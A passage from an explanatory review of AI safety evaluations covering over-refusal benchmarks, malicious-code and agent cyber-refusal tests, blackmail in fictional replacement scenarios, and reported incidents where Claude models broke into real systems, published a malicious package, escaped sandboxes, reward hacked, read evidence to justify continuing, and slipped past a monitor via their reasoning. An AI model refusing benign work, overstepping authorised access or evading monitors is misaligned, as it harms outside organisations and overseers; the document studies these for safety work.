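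The models were also inconsistent. Uppaal and colleagues worded each dual-use request five ways. On average, a model answered safely every time for 53% of the requests and unsafely every time for 21%. For the other 25%, whether the answer was safe depended on the wording.

In their most useful result, 58% of answers were unsafe when the model stayed on the risky topic but kept the answer general, compared with 52% when it answered directly and 19% when it first turned the request into a safer task and then gave concrete help with that. Vague answers can still reveal a weak point or a strategy. This is a problem for safe-completion training as OpenAI describes it, which relies partly on high-level answers.

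These percentages are approximate, since an automatic grader produced them. On dual-use requests, the grader's harm scores, on a scale from 0 to 3, differed from the human average by 0.78 points on average, while a single person's scores differed from the others' by 0.56. The models also chose which kind of answer to give, so they may have given the general answers to harder requests.

### Can models tell requests apart?

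A model's refusal rate is a poor measure of whether it refuses the right things. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts come in sets of three that ask for the same kind of work on a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous microbe, and one from a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

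The researchers scored each model on Youden's J, the share of dual-use prompts it refused minus the share of benign prompts it refused. A model that refuses everything or refuses nothing scores 0.

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 0.671 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 |
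| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |

Kimi refused the most and barely distinguished between types of prompt. Refusals of benign prompts more than doubled from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.7, while refusals of dual-use prompts were already at 100% and could not rise. Nearly all the Claude refusals came with the same kind of reason, so they may come partly from a filter around the model.

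A yes-or-no count also misses partial help. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and MiniMax M2.7 refused similar shares of the dual-use prompts (17% and 14%), but Gemini answered only 16% in full and gave partial, hedged help with 64%, while MiniMax answered 65% in full. Whether partial help is a good compromise or a leak depends on what the model left out, which the categories don't record.

Youden's J is also flawed, because it counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct. These prompts describe legitimate research. A protein that binds to a toxin, for example, might be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any model should refuse. When they used these in place of the dual-use prompts, Gemini's score rose from 0.132 to 0.922. Its first score was low because it had answered most of the ambiguous prompts, although it could refuse obviously dangerous ones.

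The same control prompts are the best evidence that much of the trade-off is avoidable. Eight models refused at least 95% of them, but those models' refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3.0% for Grok to 91.5% for Kimi. Grok refused all the clearly dangerous requests, so a model can refuse these without refusing many harmless ones. Marshall (2026) and eight co-authors take a similar view in their paper introducing BioTIER, a biology benchmark that separates the most dangerous information from ordinary science. They attribute both needless refusals and dangerous answers to safeguards that fail to make this distinction. Companies can adjust such safeguards quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, so any published front may soon be out of date.

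Better recognition of risk would not be enough by itself. Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use requests that models had answered unsafely and asked the same models how one ought to respond. Some models recommended an unrestricted answer, so they had missed the risk. Others, notably GPT-5.4, often recommended a limited answer or a refusal, so they could identify the risk but had not acted on it. On these tasks, when models stayed safe on both the benign and the dual-use version, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less useful on a scale from 0 to 1.

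Some of the trade-off would remain even if the model made no mistakes. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner can send the same prompt, and if the useful part of the answer is also the dangerous part, the model must either refuse the researcher or help the poisoner.

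## Do tests now exist for malicious code and for critical threat scenarios?

In Anthropic's 2022 study, Ganguli and colleagues saw no requests for malicious programs. Such requests might well have worked, because they had trained their models partly on Python code. They could have mentioned code in the instructions, but they wanted to leave attackers free to be creative. They also thought that people with more technical knowledge might have asked for them. Hugging Face's post called for an open dataset to fill this gap, and researchers soon supplied several.

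### Requests for malicious code

Thirteen public datasets appeared between July 2023 and October 2025, according to Young and Moody's 2026 review, *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*. The earliest, AdvBench, came out five months after the post, and only 129 of its 520 prompts ask for working code. The largest has 12,662 prompts.

The review covers tests of whether a model refuses to write malware. Other benchmarks give a model ordinary programming tasks and check whether it writes insecure code by accident. A model could do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second, for example by refusing every request for ransomware but writing a login page that an attacker could easily bypass.

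RMCBench and RedCode test refusal in two different ways. *RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sent 473 prompts to 11 models and used GPT-4 to classify the answers. The models refused 28.71% of the time. They refused 61% of requests that used openly malicious terms, 28% of those that only described what the program should do, and 12% of those that supplied malicious code to complete or translate.

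Two of the researchers checked 269 of GPT-4's labels by hand and agreed with 237 of them, or 88%. The paper gives a weighted figure of 96.2%. Most of the errors were on answers the researchers considered unclear. GPT-4 recognised all 60 real refusals and wrongly counted five other answers as refusals, so the refusal rates are probably only a little too high.

*RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested coding agents, which can run programs as well as write them. In 4,050 tests, each agent was given risky code or instructions in a sealed environment, and scripts checked what happened, for example whether the agent had deleted an important file. These tests depend much less on a judge's opinion. Another 160 prompts ask for malware, and for those GPT-4 was again the judge. GPT-4 itself refused 13.8% of them and Claude Opus refused 98.9%. Antivirus tools flagged only 4.4% of GPT-4's programs,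 which could mean that the programs were poor malware or just that the tools had not seen them before.

All these rates are for older models, and Anthropic's recent results are better. Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic reports that it also refuses more legitimate requests. According to SC Media, automated attacks on Claude Fable 5's safeguards succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 56.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic cautioned that most of the tasks were simple.

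None of the thirteen datasets came with Fleiss' kappa or a similar measure of agreement on its refusal labels. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) later merged prompts from eight of the datasets into a bank of 6,675, and five AI judges decided whether each prompt asked for working code or for knowledge about security. The paper reports a kappa of 0.767 for the judges' agreement on the 6,552 prompts that all five labelled. This kappa does not measure agreement on whether a model complied.

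The distinction between code and knowledge is still useful. In unpublished tests of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that every model refused requests for knowledge more often than matching requests for code, by between 4.5 and 71.8 percentage points. A single refusal rate for a mixed dataset therefore depends heavily on the proportion of each. The labels also seem stable, since the judges agreed with an earlier panel on 94% of the prompts that both had labelled. Only four of the five judges were new, however. Qwen3-Coder-Next is also listed as a judge in the earlier version, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, although the paper describes the two panels as having no judge in common.

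### When the model can act

A model may refuse less often when it works as an agent. In RedCode, GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% of the malware prompts as a plain model but only 30.6% when it could run its code, see the judge's score, and try again. Claude Opus's refusal rate barely changed, so the effect varies by model.

A dataset of prompts can't settle whether an agent's target has authorised an attack. Breaking into a website is a legitimate security test if the owner has agreed to it and a crime if not. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could tell a harmless practice target from a real one. When the target was an obvious dummy page at a real organisation's web address, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two GPT models refused every time. When the researchers added flawed pages to real websites, in fields such as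 healthcare and the power grid, six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time, including Sonnet 4.5, which never refused.

The models relied on superficial signs of what the target was. They examined the target and then refused, as Jones and colleagues wanted, in only 18 of 800 attempts. Even a careful agent would have trouble with many cases, because it can't reliably verify that a user has permission.

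### Power-seeking

The post's example of power-seeking was acquiring resources. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, published less than a month later in March 2023, reported an early test of this. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself or gathering resources without help. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested inclination more than ability. It placed 16 models in fictional companies and gave them a reason to act against their employer, such as a plan to replace them. Models from every developer at least sometimes resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts.

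In 2026 a model searched for resources on the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. In the exercises, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a set-up error had left them connected.

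In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number it needed to open an email account. It later found a free alternative and published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with others, or tried to hide what it had done. Mythos 5 sought money, accounts and access to finish an assigned task. A test for a lasting ambition for power would have missed this behavior, which did real harm.

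Anthropic then built simulated versions of these situations and tested its other models in them. In one, the only solution to a security exercise lay outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. In another, the model could not finish a coding task without trying to leave its sandbox, the closed environment it was meant to work in.

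| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model in both tests, but its own figures show that Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. The two columns rank the models differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave the sandbox, yet it took a severely harmful action in a third of the security exercises. Good behaviour in one scenario therefore did not reliably predict good behaviour in the other. The percentages are also rough, because an AI auditor was trying to provoke misconduct and Anthropic doesn't know how often such conditions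 arise in normal use.

A third simulation copied parts of an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. None of the eight models in the table attacked the simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 in a way that encouraged reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task), and that version attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that flawed training tasks can make such attacks more likely, and developers can fix those tasks before they test the finished model.

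### Persuasion

Researchers have tested models' willingness to persuade separately from their ability to do so. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2026) tested whether models would attempt persuasion on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. The GPT and Claude models complied with almost none of these requests, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all of them without a jailbreak.

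*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested the model's ability to persuade by having people debate social and political questions online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without those details, it did about as well as people.

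The concern in the post was a model persuading people to harm themselves or others, and neither study measured that. Researchers can't ethically attempt it on real people, so they have to measure persuasive ability on safer topics. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after debating a chatbot might still reject a call to violence. Gemini 3 Pro failed badly on willingness to attempt harmful persuasion, which is easier to test because an attempt counts as a failure even if nobody is persuaded.

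A persuasive conversation is also only one part of a propaganda campaign. Anthropic now tests whether its models will run influence operations autonomously, which is closer to how a political group or government might use them.

### Physical action

The post's example of physical action was a model ordering chemicals online, and one of OpenAI's outside testers soon came close to it. In a Financial Times podcast that OODA Loop quotes, the journalist Madhumita Murgia describes how the chemist Andrew White got GPT-4 to suggest a new chemical that could harm people and to find where to order it. Completing a purchase would be harder and would also test the supplier's own checks. But White's test showed that the danger depends on what a model is connected to, because a chatbot without internet access could have suggested the chemical but not looked up a current seller.

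Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues later tested robots controlled by language models. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), they got the robots, including a commercial robot dog, to follow harmful instructions.

Software can cause physical harm without a robot. Jones and colleagues propose that agents should refuse every attack on government, healthcare, power and transport systems, because such attacks could cause immediate injury or widespread disruption. The low refusal rates they found came from agents tested on sites in these fields. However, they measured whether an agent would attempt to attack a website, which is still several steps from causing a power cut.

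### Simulating every scenario

Developers cannot simulate every scenario that might end badly, as the post recommended, because nobody can list them all. Ganguli and colleagues called the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded". Even a small part of it is too big to cover. If situations differed in only 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the task is possible or whether the model has internet access, there would be more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

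Each combination would also need many runs, because a model doesn't behave the same way every time. If a model behaves well in all of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. After 150 faultless runs, the true rate could still be as high as 2%, and this limit would apply only to the scenario tested.

The 2026 incidents came from security exercises that had no solution within their limits and gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real. Anthropic had never tested that combination. It has since added such exercises to its pre-release tests, but it expects that other gaps remain.

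A developer must also decide what to do when results are only slightly worse. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained to accept that some tasks are impossible. The version without this training scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation. Anthropic's staff found that version much more usable, so the company released it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the training a mistake. The tests detected a difference but did not show how much it would matter.

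Simulations can also mislead because a model may recognise them. In every run of the simulated security exercise in which Mythos 5 did severe harm, it had described at least part of the situation as fake. Usually it called the whole environment simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but said the people or organisations were bots or actors. Since the exercise was in fact a simulation, the results might overstate the harm Mythos 5 would do elsewhere.

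*Agentic Misalignment* had found the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. So a simulation can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and developers can't correct for this with a single adjustment.

A model's stated belief is not a reliable guide either. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave an initial account of three of the four cases and attributed the attacks to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew this explanation in September, after replaying the Mythos 5 incident with stronger evidence that the systems were real. In the replays, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.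 Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Replaying an incident with one detail changed can reveal more than adding another scenario. In a second case, Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was nearly the same as the fictional target's. When Anthropic restarted the model at points during the attack, it continued to access the company's system 69% of the time. Adding a record showing that the company was long established barely changed this rate (67%), but a notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct message forbidding access reduced it to zero. The model had already accepted that the company was real but had assumed it was allowed to attack. Anthropic could identify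 this cause without simulating every possible exercise, but only after the harm had occurred.

Finally, a simulated dangerous situation can become a real one. Anthropic's four cases began when people set up the tests incorrectly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A better set-up would have prevented the first kind of failure, but preventing the other two kinds requires developers to limit what a model can do even when it has or finds a connection.

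They also need to notice when a test goes wrong. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and missed the fourth incident, which dated from January. It found that incident in August, then widened the search to 481 million records and found no others as serious. One of its automatic monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack even with the full record. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the events as not real. When Anthropic removed that reasoning, leaving only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.
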